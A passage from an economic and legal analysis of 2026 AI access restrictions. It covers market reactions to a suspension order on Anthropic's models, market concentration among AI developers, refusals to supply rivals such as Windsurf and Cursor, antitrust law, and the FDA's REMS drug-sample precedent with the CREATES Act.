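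Seven companies also agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares at the offer price, led by Google and Nvidia with about $10 billion each. Their purchases are weaker evidence of confidence because all seven supply chips or computing capacity and benefit when Anthropic spends more. Even without them, Anthropic raised more than half as much as the $132 billion in cash and short-term investments it held at the end of June, so it was clearly not short of money for training.

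A strong listing does not prove that investors ignored the risk of another order. If they saw a 10% chance of a suspension that would destroy a fifth of Anthropic's value, they would pay 2% less for the shares, or about $30 billion less for a company worth $1.5 trillion. The first trade was 34% above the price that Anthropic and its banks had set the evening before, and a 2% effect would be impossible to find in a valuation that uncertain.

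Anthropic's valuation also rose more slowly than its revenue. In May, private investors valued the company at $965 billion, about 20.5 times its annualised revenue. At the offer price it was worth about $1.5 trillion, including employees' share options and similar claims, or 18.5 times annualised revenue. Some of the fall in the multiple could be a discount for political risk, but investors also tend to pay a lower multiple when growth slows. The doubts that Krudy reported were mostly about things other than political risk. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer of the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, found the valuation too high given the unknowns about the size of the market and Anthropic's protection from competitors.

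Trading in the days after the order is a more direct test, though the market was very thin. According to the Miami Herald article, a contract tracking Anthropic's pre-listing value fell by about 3.7%. Mowshowitz estimates that prediction markets lowered their valuation of the company by about 4% in October because of its third-quarter revenue. On these figures, traders reacted to the loss of Anthropic's best models about as strongly as they did to one disappointing quarter.

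### Spending on computing capacity

Anthropic kept signing very large contracts for computing capacity after the order. Its commitments total about $901 billion in the final prospectus, according to Bercea. Between 1 January and 1 June, before the order, Anthropic signed or amended agreements with minimum payments of about $417 billion, or $83 billion a month. In the seven weeks between 30 September and the final prospectus, it added about $112 billion, or roughly $70 billion a month. This small drop is weak evidence of a slowdown, because a single contract can be worth more than a month's average. Some of the later agreements are also conditional, and the totals do not separate capacity for training from capacity for serving customers.

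The contracts also give cloud companies reason to keep building. Anthropic has promised Google at least $121 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036. But cloud companies' capital spending is a poor measure of the June order's effect. They plan data centres years in advance and build them for many customers, so their spending could keep rising for some time even if one developer scaled back its next model. Investors in chipmakers also did not seem to expect a cut in spending. Chip shares fell sharply in early June, before the order, but had recovered by 18 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable.

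These figures show no fall in investment, but one could easily go unnoticed. If the order had led Anthropic to commit 5% less than it otherwise would have, the missing contracts would be worth about $47 billion. Outsiders would still have seen $901 billion of commitments, without knowing what the company had originally planned. A smaller developer that abandoned a model for fear of a suspension would be even harder to detect, since it might never have announced the project.

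## Do restrictions entrench the leading AI developers?

Restrictions on access may also affect how many developers stay in the market. If the restrictions burden small developers more than large ones, or let the leaders decide who may compete with them, a few companies could keep their position longer than the quality of their models justifies. Market statistics cannot yet show whether this is happening, because they differ on how concentrated the market is and the main ones end before the first access list of April 2026.

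### How concentrated the market is

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration for inference, the business of running language models for paying customers, fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. That is equivalent to going from 2.2 equal-sized firms to 4.8. OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek went from nothing to 13% within 18 months. Du concludes that the market is correcting itself and that antitrust action has become less urgent. But Du had no sales volumes and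 estimated the shares from proxies. The study also uses an outdated threshold of 2,500 for a "highly concentrated" market, which American merger guidelines lowered to 1,800 in 2023. By the newer standard, the market is still highly concentrated.

Spending by business customers looks more concentrated. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites market shares for the end of 2025 from Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, with Anthropic in first place. In a survey by a16z, another venture capital firm, OpenAI received more than half of large companies' spending on models. The two sources rank different companies first, but both imply a higher concentration index than Du's. One reason is that the leaders' models cost more, so their share of spending exceeds their share of use.

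Computing capacity is a third possible measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five American developers had in December 2025, in units equivalent to one Nvidia H100 chip. The figures combine capacity used for research, training and serving customers, so they do not show shares of training capacity. They are also uncertain, with the estimate for Google DeepMind ranging from 1.0 to 2.5 million units.

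| Measure | Largest shares | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, early 2026 (Du) | OpenAI 34%, DeepSeek 13% | 2,086 |
| Business spending, end of 2025 (Menlo Ventures) | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 2,770 to 2,914 |
| Business spending (a16z) | OpenAI about 56% | at least 3,136 |
| Computing capacity of five developers, December 2025 (Epoch AI) | OpenAI 28%, Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19% | about 2,200 |

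The last figure treats the five developers as the whole market, and including Chinese developers would lower it. Chip ownership is a separate question because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Ownership was becoming more concentrated while Du's measure of concentration among sellers of inference was falling.

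### The cost of vetting customers and securing models

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj argue in *Old Moats for New Models* that patents and secrecy will not keep new AI developers out for long. They still expect a concentrated market, because established companies control what a developer needs besides the invention. They list six such assets, including computing power, private training data and "safety and governance procedures".

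An access list adds to those procedures because the developer has to check who its customers are and what they want the model for, monitor their use, and protect the weights from theft. Each organisation that joined Project Glasswing in June had to meet entry requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Some of this work grows with the number of customers and costs a small developer proportionately less, but the rest is a fixed cost. If the fixed part costs $50 million a year, it takes 0.06% of revenue from a company with Anthropic's annualised $81 billion, but 25% from one with $200 million.

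Not having nationality checks can also be expensive. In June, Anthropic had to shut out its American customers along with its foreign ones because it had no such checks. A developer with these checks would lose only part of its sales under a similar order, and large developers can afford them more easily.

For frontier developers, though, these costs are small compared with the cost of computing. Brookings notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has attributed the small number of competitors to the expense of developing models. Even Apple chose to use Google's models instead of building its own. If training a model costs $1 billion, a $50 million access system adds 5%, which would rarely decide whether a company enters. The same system could easily keep out a small company that spends $5 million adapting an open-weight model for security testing.

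Rules can spare small developers by applying only to AI systems above a certain level of ability, as the American executive order does with its classified test. But a growing developer then faces the full cost of compliance as soon as it crosses the threshold. If its next model would raise its yearly profit by $40 million but also bring it under rules that cost $50 million, it is better off staying below the threshold than challenging the leaders.

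### Refusing to supply competitors

The leading developers' terms let them turn away customers who compete with them. Google and OpenAI forbid customers from using their services or output to develop competing models. Anthropic's terms are broader and forbid building "a competing product or service", which could include a programming tool or a legal research service. Brookings warns that any company building on these models could lose access when the developer enters its market.

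In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of the direct access to its Claude 3 models for Windsurf, a start-up that makes a programming tool, with less than a week's notice. Brookings dates this to April, but The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* reported it on 4 June, shortly after news that OpenAI planned to buy the company. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, confirmed that the takeover reports were the main reason, saying "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. Windsurf replied that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity, and offered its users Google's Gemini at a discount.

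Two similar cases followed. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI, which had been comparing Claude with its own models before launching GPT-5. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked Elon Musk's xAI, which had been using Claude through the programming tool Cursor.

The next dispute, over Cursor, was the largest. SpaceX, which had by then absorbed xAI, agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor's owner for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase in August, according to a news agency report by Shah and Kalia. On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor and would not provide its next model, Astra. It proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that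 Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. The contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner.

Cursor got 76 days' notice, much more than Windsurf got, and it had alternatives. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cursor had since July offered Grok 4.5, a model it launched jointly with Musk's AI business. Programmers could also keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly. Even so, IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the decision turned access to models into a means of competing and strengthened OpenAI's own programming tool, Codex. OpenAI's stated concern about misuse may be genuine, but it also had a commercial reason to withdraw its models, so the decision is weak evidence of its motive.

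In all four cases, the customer was a rival model developer or a company that a rival had bought or reportedly planned to buy. Independent application makers have fared better so far. Anthropic was still supplying Cursor in January 2026, eleven months after launching a competing product, Claude Code. The refusals mainly make it harder for a developer to grow by buying a popular application. If 30% of an application's income comes from users who would leave without a rival's model, the application is worth about 30% less to a developer that the rival refuses to supply. This hurts challengers more than leaders that already have successful applications. One such challenger, SpaceX's AI business, had the least computing capacity of the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates.

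### Keeping the best model for internal use

A developer can use its new model before anyone else, and limiting who can buy the model prolongs that head start for its own researchers and products. Suppose the model makes research 20% faster and competitors cannot get it for six months. The developer gains 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 months of progress. But a competitor whose own unreleased model makes its research 15% faster falls behind by only 0.3 months. Internal use therefore widens the leading group's advantage over everyone else more than it widens the gaps within the group.

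Rival model developers also lose little by being left off an access list. Anthropic's terms bar them from using its models to build competing ones, even when those models are on general sale. Companies that sell applications may lose more. Anthropic also supplies Mythos 5.2 through a security product for large customers, so a security company without access may have to compete with a product built on a model it cannot buy.

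Limits on sales can also free computing capacity for research. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its capacity about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. If a restriction left a tenth of the capacity for serving customers idle, OpenAI could use it to increase its research capacity by about a tenth. The benefit could only be temporary, because OpenAI would also lose revenue that pays for computers. The June order was less favourable to internal use than an access list, because it barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from access.

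The least certain part of the case for entrenchment is how much these advantages matter. Outsiders cannot see how often a developer uses its unreleased models or how much they speed up its research. They would have to infer the effect from the quality of later models, which also depends on spending, staff and luck.

### Falling costs, open-weight models and lost sales

Training keeps getting cheaper, which helps both the leaders and the companies trying to catch up. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe two effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so the companies with the largest budgets move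 ahead again.

The performance a developer gets for its money depends on how many computing operations each dollar buys and how well algorithms use them. Both improve over time. If these improvements halve the cost of a given level of performance each year, matching a leading model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost $125 million in three years. But the cost of training a leading model at least doubles each year, so the leading model at that point will cost at least $8 billion. A small developer could then afford to match today's leading model but not the new one.

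Restricting access to a model does not stop the access effect, in which rising compute efficiency lets more developers reach a given capability, so withholding the model from customers gives its owner only a temporary advantage. Whether repeated advantages of this kind entrench the leaders depends on how much customers need the very best model. Pilz and colleagues point out that some tasks have a ceiling; once programs could read handwritten digits almost perfectly, a better program was worth little. In direct contests such as trading or litigation, a small lead can be worth a great deal. Breaking into computers and defending them is also a contest, so a lead may keep its value in the abilities that governments and developers most want to restrict.

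The argument is conceptual and includes no estimate of market shares. It rests on the assumption that all developers benefit equally from better hardware and algorithms. In practice, the leaders keep some improvements secret, which makes it harder for others to catch up. A leader's early success can also bring it customers and economies of scale that outlast its technical advantage.

Prices fit the idea of two effects fairly well. Du argues that cheap open-weight models such as DeepSeek's R1 cap what closed developers can charge. But the cap mostly applies to abilities that open-weight models have already matched. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, cost about half as much as ordinary ones in the quarter of R1's release, and 23 times as much in the next quarter, when OpenAI introduced o3. Du also found that prices halved about every 13 months for the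 cheapest tier of models and every 19 months for the middle tier, while those of the most expensive models followed no clear trend. The last result rests on only twelve prices, but it suggests that open-weight competition is weakest for the newest models, which are the ones that restrictions cover.

Restrictions also reduce the leaders' sales, as Anthropic found in June. Lost sales reduce concentration only if the customers go to smaller suppliers. Using Menlo's market shares, the Herfindahl index would fall by 60 if Anthropic lost ten percentage points to OpenAI, but by 690 if it lost one point to each of ten newcomers. Some customers who avoided Fable 5 last summer went to OpenAI, so an order against a single company may weaken that company without helping newcomers gain share.

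### Competition law on refusals to supply

Companies can generally choose their customers. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that even a monopolist usually has no duty to help its rivals. The Court left a narrow exception, from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), for a monopolist that ends a long and profitable arrangement without a legitimate business reason. OpenAI had worked with Cursor for nearly four years, but it gave reasons for stopping, and most of the estimates above put its market share well below what American courts usually require for a monopoly. Brookings concludes that current law offers application makers little protection. It favours a ban on unreasonable discrimination between similarly placed customers, which would need a new statute. A developer could keep an access list under such a rule if it judged competitors by the same security criteria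 as everyone else.

European Union law can be stricter, but only for dominant companies, and the European Commission considers dominance unlikely below a 40% market share. Traditionally, a dominant company had to supply a rival only if the rival could not do without the product. The EU's Court of Justice relaxed this test in February 2025, in a case about Google's Android Auto. If a company has developed a platform for others to use, refusing access can now be unlawful even when rivals could survive without it. A model that a developer sells through an API looks much like such a platform. The court also accepted that a real threat to the platform's security can justify a refusal, so the outcome of a dispute over an access list would probably depend on the evidence of risk. European rules on changing cloud providers help customers who are cut off even less, because they protect only those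 who choose to leave a supplier, as Constantin points out.

Britain's law on dominant firms is similar, though the 2025 judgment does not bind its courts. In 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) warned that companies controlling the inputs for foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build applications) might restrict access to them to protect themselves from competition. A 2024 act also lets the CMA set rules of conduct for large technology companies that it designates.

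The CMA, the European Commission, the US Justice Department and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a joint statement in July 2024. They named concentrated control of chips, computing power, data and expertise as a risk, and called for fair dealing, interoperability and choice. FTC staff added in January 2025 that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could limit others' access to computing power and make it harder to change supplier. These documents raise concerns but are not binding, and they predate the access lists of 2026. They give no guidance on how to weigh a security reason for exclusion against its effect on competition.

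Whether Anthropic counts as dominant depends largely on how a court defines the market. Menlo estimated that Anthropic had about 40% of business spending on models, and a customer it refused could go to OpenAI or Google. But in a market limited to models that can find serious software flaws on their own, Anthropic might have been dominant in April. An excluded company would have to prove that customers had no substitute, and it might have only a few months to do so before a comparable model went on sale.

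### Joint limits on release

Agreements between competitors carry more antitrust risk for developers than decisions they make alone. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, even between companies without a monopoly. Writing in ProMarket, Madhavi Singh argues that Project Glasswing could break this law if its members shared commercially useful information or collectively kept others out. For example, Google was a partner and could secure its browser early, while OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were not among the named partners. The exclusion argument is weaker if Anthropic alone chose the partners, because a supplier choosing its own customers is not a boycott by those customers.

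Singh recommends that companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a plan. The department issued several quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic for companies cooperating to supply protective equipment. A letter could limit what Glasswing's members share and how long their exclusive access lasts. Companies have had less general guidance since the US agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024. The agencies began an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026.

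Developers may want to cooperate more closely than Glasswing requires, for example by agreeing to pause development together if a model crosses a danger threshold. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust action can deter such agreements even when they would benefit the public. He proposes legal protections modelled on existing ones for joint research and information sharing. However, a joint pause is also an agreement to limit output, and competition law is especially strict about such agreements.

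A lawsuit filed in a California federal court on 18 September 2026 raises this issue. Four subscribers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say the alleged agreement reduces the value of their subscriptions, and they want to represent other subscribers too. Their main evidence is that on 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown, and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with him. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers asked the government to support a global slowdown of automated AI development.

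The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They must therefore show that the leaders agreed with one another, not just that they expressed similar opinions. Under the Supreme Court's 2007 *Twombly* decision, similar conduct alone is not enough, and a complaint needs facts that make an agreement plausible. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety discussions, which suggests he saw the legal risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that safety work need not wait for an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said he would never support an exemption because such powerful companies could use it to stifle competition.

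Informal government approval would not remove the antitrust risk of an agreement between developers. Since a 1940 case about oil companies, American courts have held that an illegal agreement does not become lawful because officials encouraged it. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 in June raises less concern because the company was responding to a government request, not to an agreement with Anthropic. If several developers used the same government process to agree on a common release date, they would need firmer legal protection.

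A joint slowdown would not necessarily entrench the companies that agreed to it. It would stop them from overtaking one another, but developers outside the agreement could keep advancing. If the leaders were six months ahead and paused for three, an outsider that kept its pace would halve the gap. The agreement would protect the leaders' position only if it also slowed outsiders, for example through rules that the leaders persuaded governments to impose on everyone.

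## What happened when safety limits on medicines were used against competitors?

American drug makers had to decide whether to supply rivals long before AI developers did. Sales of some of their drugs were restricted for safety reasons, and for years they used those restrictions to keep the drugs from companies that wanted to copy them. Several public bodies examined the practice, and one estimated how much the government would save if a law banned it.

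### How the FDA limits access to a dangerous drug

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines for sale in the United States. Since 2007 it has been able to require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for a drug whose benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks. The mildest kind is a leaflet for patients. The strictest kind includes "elements to assure safe use", which can require doctors to take special training, pharmacies to get certified, and patients to join a register or have regular tests. The manufacturer has to set up the programme, so a company controls access to its own product on the government's behalf.

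The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 74 active drug safety programmes, known as REMS, covering 523 drugs in March 2019. About three quarters of the drugs were painkillers or treatments for opioid dependence. According to GAO's *Generic Drug Development* (2019), 35 of the programmes limited supply to certified pharmacies, hospitals or clinics. The public insurance schemes Medicare and Medicaid spent at least $11.8 billion in 2017 on the REMS drugs that generic companies must test their copies against.

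### How the limits keep generic drugs out

A generic drug has the same active ingredient as the original and costs much less, partly because its maker doesn't have to repeat the original's clinical trials. The maker has to show only that its version delivers the same amount of the ingredient to the body in the same time (bioequivalence), usually by testing it against the original. This testing requires 1,500 to 5,000 units of the original, according to *Statement from FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, M.D., on new agency efforts*.

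A generic company normally buys samples of the brand-name drug from a wholesaler. If a safety programme keeps the drug away from wholesalers, the company has to ask the brand-name maker, which can refuse on safety grounds or set conditions that its rival cannot meet. Without samples, the generic company cannot do the test it needs to apply for approval, so the brand-name maker can keep its price up, possibly even after its patents expire.

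This is a cheap form of input foreclosure. The developer in the earlier example of two firms and one model gave up a large yearly fee by refusing a customer, but a drug maker gives up a single sale of a few thousand capsules and protects far more revenue. *Lost Prescription Drug Savings from Use of REMS Programs* (Brill, 2014) uses an industry figure that generics fill 95% of prescriptions once they are available. At that rate, a drug with sales of $1 billion a year would lose about $79 million in revenue for every month of generic competition.

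Brand-name makers could also delay generic competitors during negotiations over shared safety systems. If a drug's safety programme included elements to assure safe use, a generic maker normally had to agree on a shared system with the brand-name maker before the FDA would approve the copy. They had to settle costs, confidentiality and liability. One generic company told GAO that the talks took almost two years, and another said that the brand-name makers would not meet with it. The FDA could waive the requirement, but by 2019 it had granted only three of 13 requests.

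The 2007 law prohibited companies from using these safety elements to "block or delay approval" of a generic, but it did not require them to sell samples. An early version of the law had included such a requirement, and one chamber of Congress backed one in 2012, but neither provision became law. Some brand-name makers may also have had honest safety concerns. Two of the five that GAO interviewed said they limited distribution for safety reasons, and according to the FDA, some feared that supplying samples would violate their own programmes.

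### Celgene's thalidomide and lenalidomide

Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960. Celgene later sold it in the United States as Thalomid, and sold a related drug, lenalidomide, as Revlimid. The case for tight control of both drugs was strong. When Revlimid went on sale, only a limited number of specialty pharmacies could dispense it, in 28-day supplies, according to FDA (2005).

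The generic drug maker Mylan sued Celgene in 2014. According to FDA Law Blog's *New Jersey District Court Issues First Written Opinion in REMS Antitrust Litigation* (2015), Mylan alleged that Celgene used the safety programme as a pretext for refusing it samples, even after the FDA had found Mylan's safety precautions acceptable. Mylan also said that it had offered the full retail price, and that Celgene had supplied research organisations outside the restricted network. If so, Celgene could supply laboratories safely and was choosing which ones to supply.

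Celgene replied that a company may choose its customers, that Congress had declined to create a duty to sell, that its patents blocked Mylan anyway, and that Mylan could develop new drugs of its own. The FTC disagreed in the *Federal Trade Commission's Brief as Amicus Curiae*, filed in June 2014. It relied on *Aspen Skiing* and on *Otter Tail* (1973), in which an electricity company refused to carry power to towns that wanted to run their own supply. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court had explained that those two refusals were suspect because the monopolist gave up profitable sales, turned down even the full retail price, or withheld something it was already selling to others. In the FTC's view, Mylan's allegations fitted all three circumstances.

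Two of the FTC's other arguments would be harder to make for an AI model. First, the FTC argued that Mylan wanted a one-time purchase, so a court would not have to supervise a continuing relationship between competitors. A company excluded from a model needs a continuing service, and a court would have to monitor the service's price and quality. Second, the FTC argued that American law expressly allows generic companies to test a patented drug before the patent expires, so that competition can start promptly afterwards. AI companies have no such exemption from the terms that bar them from using a model to build a rival.

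The FTC took Mylan's allegations as true for the sake of argument, and accepted that Celgene might still prove a legitimate reason for refusing Mylan. The judge allowed the monopolisation claim to proceed. In 2018 Celgene tried and failed to end the case before trial, according to Saiber (2018), a law firm that represented Mylan. It settled with Mylan for $62 million in July 2019, days after agreeing to pay $55 million in a related class action, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Celgene resolves cancer drug antitrust case with Mylan* (2019). Together, the two sums equal about six weeks of the revenue a $1 billion drug would lose to generics. Because the case settled, no court decided whether Celgene had broken the law by refusing Mylan.

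It is also unclear how much the refusals delayed generic competition, because patents were an obstacle too. In 2023 the FDA gave one generic version of thalidomide only tentative approval, noting that a patent still protected Thalomid. A later complaint by purchasers of the two drugs alleged several kinds of monopolising conduct, but it failed in June 2024. Sanofi cited that ruling in its own defence against Mylan, in *Defendants' Notice of Supplemental Authority in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2024).

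The safety limits remain under a shared system that the FDA has since approved for lenalidomide products, and pregnancies among patients must still be reported. Controls on who receives a dangerous drug can therefore continue when more than one company makes it.

### The FDA's list of complaints

In May 2018 the FDA publicly listed the drugs for which generic companies had asked for its help in getting samples. The first list contained 164 inquiries about 52 drugs, according to Generics Bulletin's *REMS Abuse Website*. By February 2019 there were 14 inquiries about Actelion's Tracleer and 13 about Revlimid (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Updates List of Brand Name Companies Blocking Generic Applicants*).

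GAO counted 25 drugs on the February list with a safety programme (REMS) that limited distribution and 29 without. Brand-name makers could get the same result without a programme by writing restrictions into their contracts with wholesalers and pharmacies, though a programme gave them a better excuse. Abolishing every REMS would therefore have left most of the listed drugs as hard to obtain as before.

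The list is weak evidence of how often companies refused to provide samples. The FDA had not investigated the complaints, and several could concern the same drug. Two of the five brand-name makers GAO interviewed said they knew of no requests for samples. Some generic companies may have gone straight to the FDA because they expected trouble. But the list also leaves out companies that gave up on a drug without complaining. It is also hard to tell whether publicity worked, because inquiries were already falling before the list appeared.

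The FDA also wrote letters assuring brand-name makers that supplying samples to a particular generic company would not violate their safety programme. Three of the four generic companies GAO interviewed found the letters useless, because a brand-name maker could still refuse. Two brand-name makers said they now asked for a letter when a generic company wanted samples. A group representing generic companies complained that the letters had become another obstacle to getting them.

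### Two estimates of the cost

The best-known estimate of the damage is $5.4 billion a year, from Brill's 2014 study, which the generic drug makers' trade association paid for. Eight generic companies named drugs they could not get samples of. After removing duplicates and drugs without sales data, Brill had 40 drugs with combined annual sales of $7.6 billion. He assumed that generics would take 95% of prescriptions at a 75% discount:

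$7.6 billion × 0.95 × 0.75 = $5.4 billion.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the companies' reports and on generics being ready to sell. The companies reported that only 16 of the 40 drugs were restricted through a REMS, although the study's title attributes the whole loss to REMS programmes. The calculation also does not account for patents. The best-selling drug had sales of about $1.5 billion, so if a patent would have kept generic versions of it off the market anyway, the estimate falls by about $1.1 billion.

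The size of the discount matters even more. According to the FTC's brief, the first generic costs only 20% to 30% less than the original, and discounts reach 85% or more once several companies compete. If each of the 40 drugs attracted a single generic at 25% off, the saving would be $1.8 billion. Having only one generic is plausible for the smaller drugs, since half of the 40 had sales of about $59 million or less. Brill considered his estimate conservative because he used a smaller discount than the FDA's figure of 80% to 85% and his data left out some sales channels.

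An update for the same trade association raised the figure from $5.4 billion to $13.4 billion a year, according to the Biosimilars Council's *New Study Finds Patients, Government and Insurance Lose $13.4B in Potential Savings* (2018). The announcement called this a 250% increase, but the new figure is about 2.5 times the old one, an increase of about 150%.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyzes the cost of bills for Congress, estimated only how much the federal government would save if generic companies could sue for samples. CBO's *H.R. 965, the CREATES Act of 2019* (2019) estimated that the bill would reduce the deficit by $3.9 billion through 2029, with $3.3 billion from lower spending and $0.6 billion from higher revenue. The estimated savings start at $55 million in 2021 and peak at $637 million in 2028.

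Brill put the federal government's share of the annual loss at $1.8 billion, almost three times CBO's peak year. The two figures measure different things, because Brill assumed that generic versions of all 40 drugs were already on sale, while CBO estimated only the change the bill would make compared with existing law. CBO had no stake in the outcome, but its estimate omits how many drugs it expected the bill to affect and how much sooner their generics would arrive, so outsiders cannot check it as easily as Brill's. The estimate also applies to a House committee's version, and Congress did not pass the bill until December.

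### What the CREATES Act changed

The CREATES Act gave generic companies a right to sue and set deadlines, which Coleman, in *Overview*, an FDA presentation, sets out. For a drug whose safety programme has elements to assure safe use, the steps are:

1. The generic company sends the FDA its safety plan for the tests, and the FDA has 120 days to decide whether it protects people as well as the brand-name maker's programme does.
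2. If the FDA approves, the generic company sends the authorisation to the brand-name maker with a request for samples.
3. The brand-name maker has 20 days to make an offer and 31 days to deliver, at no more than its latest wholesale list price and without extra conditions.
4. If it fails to deliver, the generic company can sue.

For other drugs, the generic company skips the first step. A brand-name maker can defend itself by showing that it had no access to the drug, that wholesalers were free to sell it and could supply enough, or that the generic company did not answer its offer in time.

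If the generic company wins, the court orders the brand-name maker to sell the samples and awards legal costs. If the brand-name maker delayed without a legitimate business reason or disobeyed an order, the court can also add a penalty large enough to deter refusals. The penalty can't exceed the drug's revenue from the delivery deadline until the samples arrive. If a drug earns $1 billion a year and the samples are six months late, the maximum is $500 million. Delaying generic competition by six months would protect about $475 million of revenue, so the maximum penalty would exceed that gain.

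Brand-name drug makers used to decide both whether a buyer could handle a drug safely and whether to sell to that buyer. Under the law, the FDA now makes the safety decision, and if it approves the buyer, the manufacturer has to sell. An AI developer with an access list still makes both decisions, unless the government steps in.

Generic companies have used the new process. Pink Sheet's *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline* reports that the FDA had issued 60 authorisations and denied two. Pink Sheet also reported that, in the first lawsuit under the act, Teva sued Amicus Therapeutics for samples of Galafold, a treatment for Fabry disease, and dropped the case once Amicus agreed to supply them. The FDA took down its list of complaints, saying in *Access to Product Samples* that the list had served its purpose. It did not publish guidance explaining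 the authorisation process until September 2022, nearly three years after the act passed, according to AgencyIQ's *Behind schedule, FDA releases guidance describing process for obtaining access*.

These figures show that generic companies now have a workable way to ask for samples, but not how many cheaper drugs reached patients sooner, which CBO's $3.9 billion estimate depends on. A company with samples still has to pass the tests, win approval and deal with any patents.

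### The end of the clozapine programme

Clozapine treats schizophrenia that other drugs have failed to help, but it can cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells. From the drug's American launch around 1990, patients had to have regular blood tests to keep receiving it. A later FDA safety programme, called a REMS, also required doctors and pharmacies to be certified and doctors to report test results to a central system. The FDA ended the programme in 2025, concluding that the risk remained but that the programme was no longer necessary for the drug's benefits to outweigh it. The FDA also expected the change to reduce paperwork and make clozapine easier to get. Doctors should still test patients' blood, but pharmacies can now dispense the drug without a reported result.

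Generic makers already sold clozapine under the same restrictions, so this programme did not keep them out. It did burden patients, doctors and pharmacies, and it probably moved some sales to other antipsychotics that doctors could prescribe with less trouble. This kind of shift can last for decades without any competitor complaining, because the companies that gain sales have no reason to object and it is hard to count how many patients lose out.

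### Production quotas for stimulants

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) limits how much of certain controlled substances companies may make each year, including the amphetamine in medicines for attention deficit disorder. It sets a national total and divides it among manufacturers. The limits are meant to leave little surplus for illegal sale, but patients can be left without medicine if quotas are too low or go to the wrong manufacturers.

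During an amphetamine shortage around 2012, the DEA and the FDA disagreed about whether the quotas were to blame and whether there was a shortage at all. The FDA looked at individual products, some of which pharmacies could not get, while the DEA considered the total supply of amphetamine medicines sufficient. In a joint letter in 2023 about a later shortage, the two agencies pointed out that manufacturers had not used their full quotas.

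Quotas can still cause a shortage when part of the total goes unused. Suppose the DEA allows 100 units and gives one company 60 and another 40. The first has production problems and makes only 30. The second has customers for 60 but must stop at 40. The companies leave 30 units of quota unused while patients go without 20 that the second company could have made. The total was high enough, but the second company's quota caused the shortage. Measuring how much the limit contributed to an actual shortage would require data on each company's quota, output and unfilled orders.

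### How CBO turns lower returns into fewer drugs

None of these cases shows whether a restriction discourages companies from developing new products. CBO has a model for that question, which it built mainly to assess limits on drug prices. The same logic applies to anything that lowers a product's expected return.

A new drug goes through three phases of human trials, each usually more expensive than the last. In CBO's model, a company starts a phase only if it expects to earn more than the phase will cost, and it can stop after any phase. For phase II, Adams (2025), in *CBO's Model of Drug Development*, gives the condition as

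p₂ × E[max(p₃ × R − C₃, 0)] > C₂.

R is the present value of the drug's lifetime revenue, C₂ and C₃ are the costs of phases II and III, and p₂ and p₃ are the chances of completing them successfully. E is the expected value. The "max" is there because a company that expects a loss can abandon the drug and lose nothing more.

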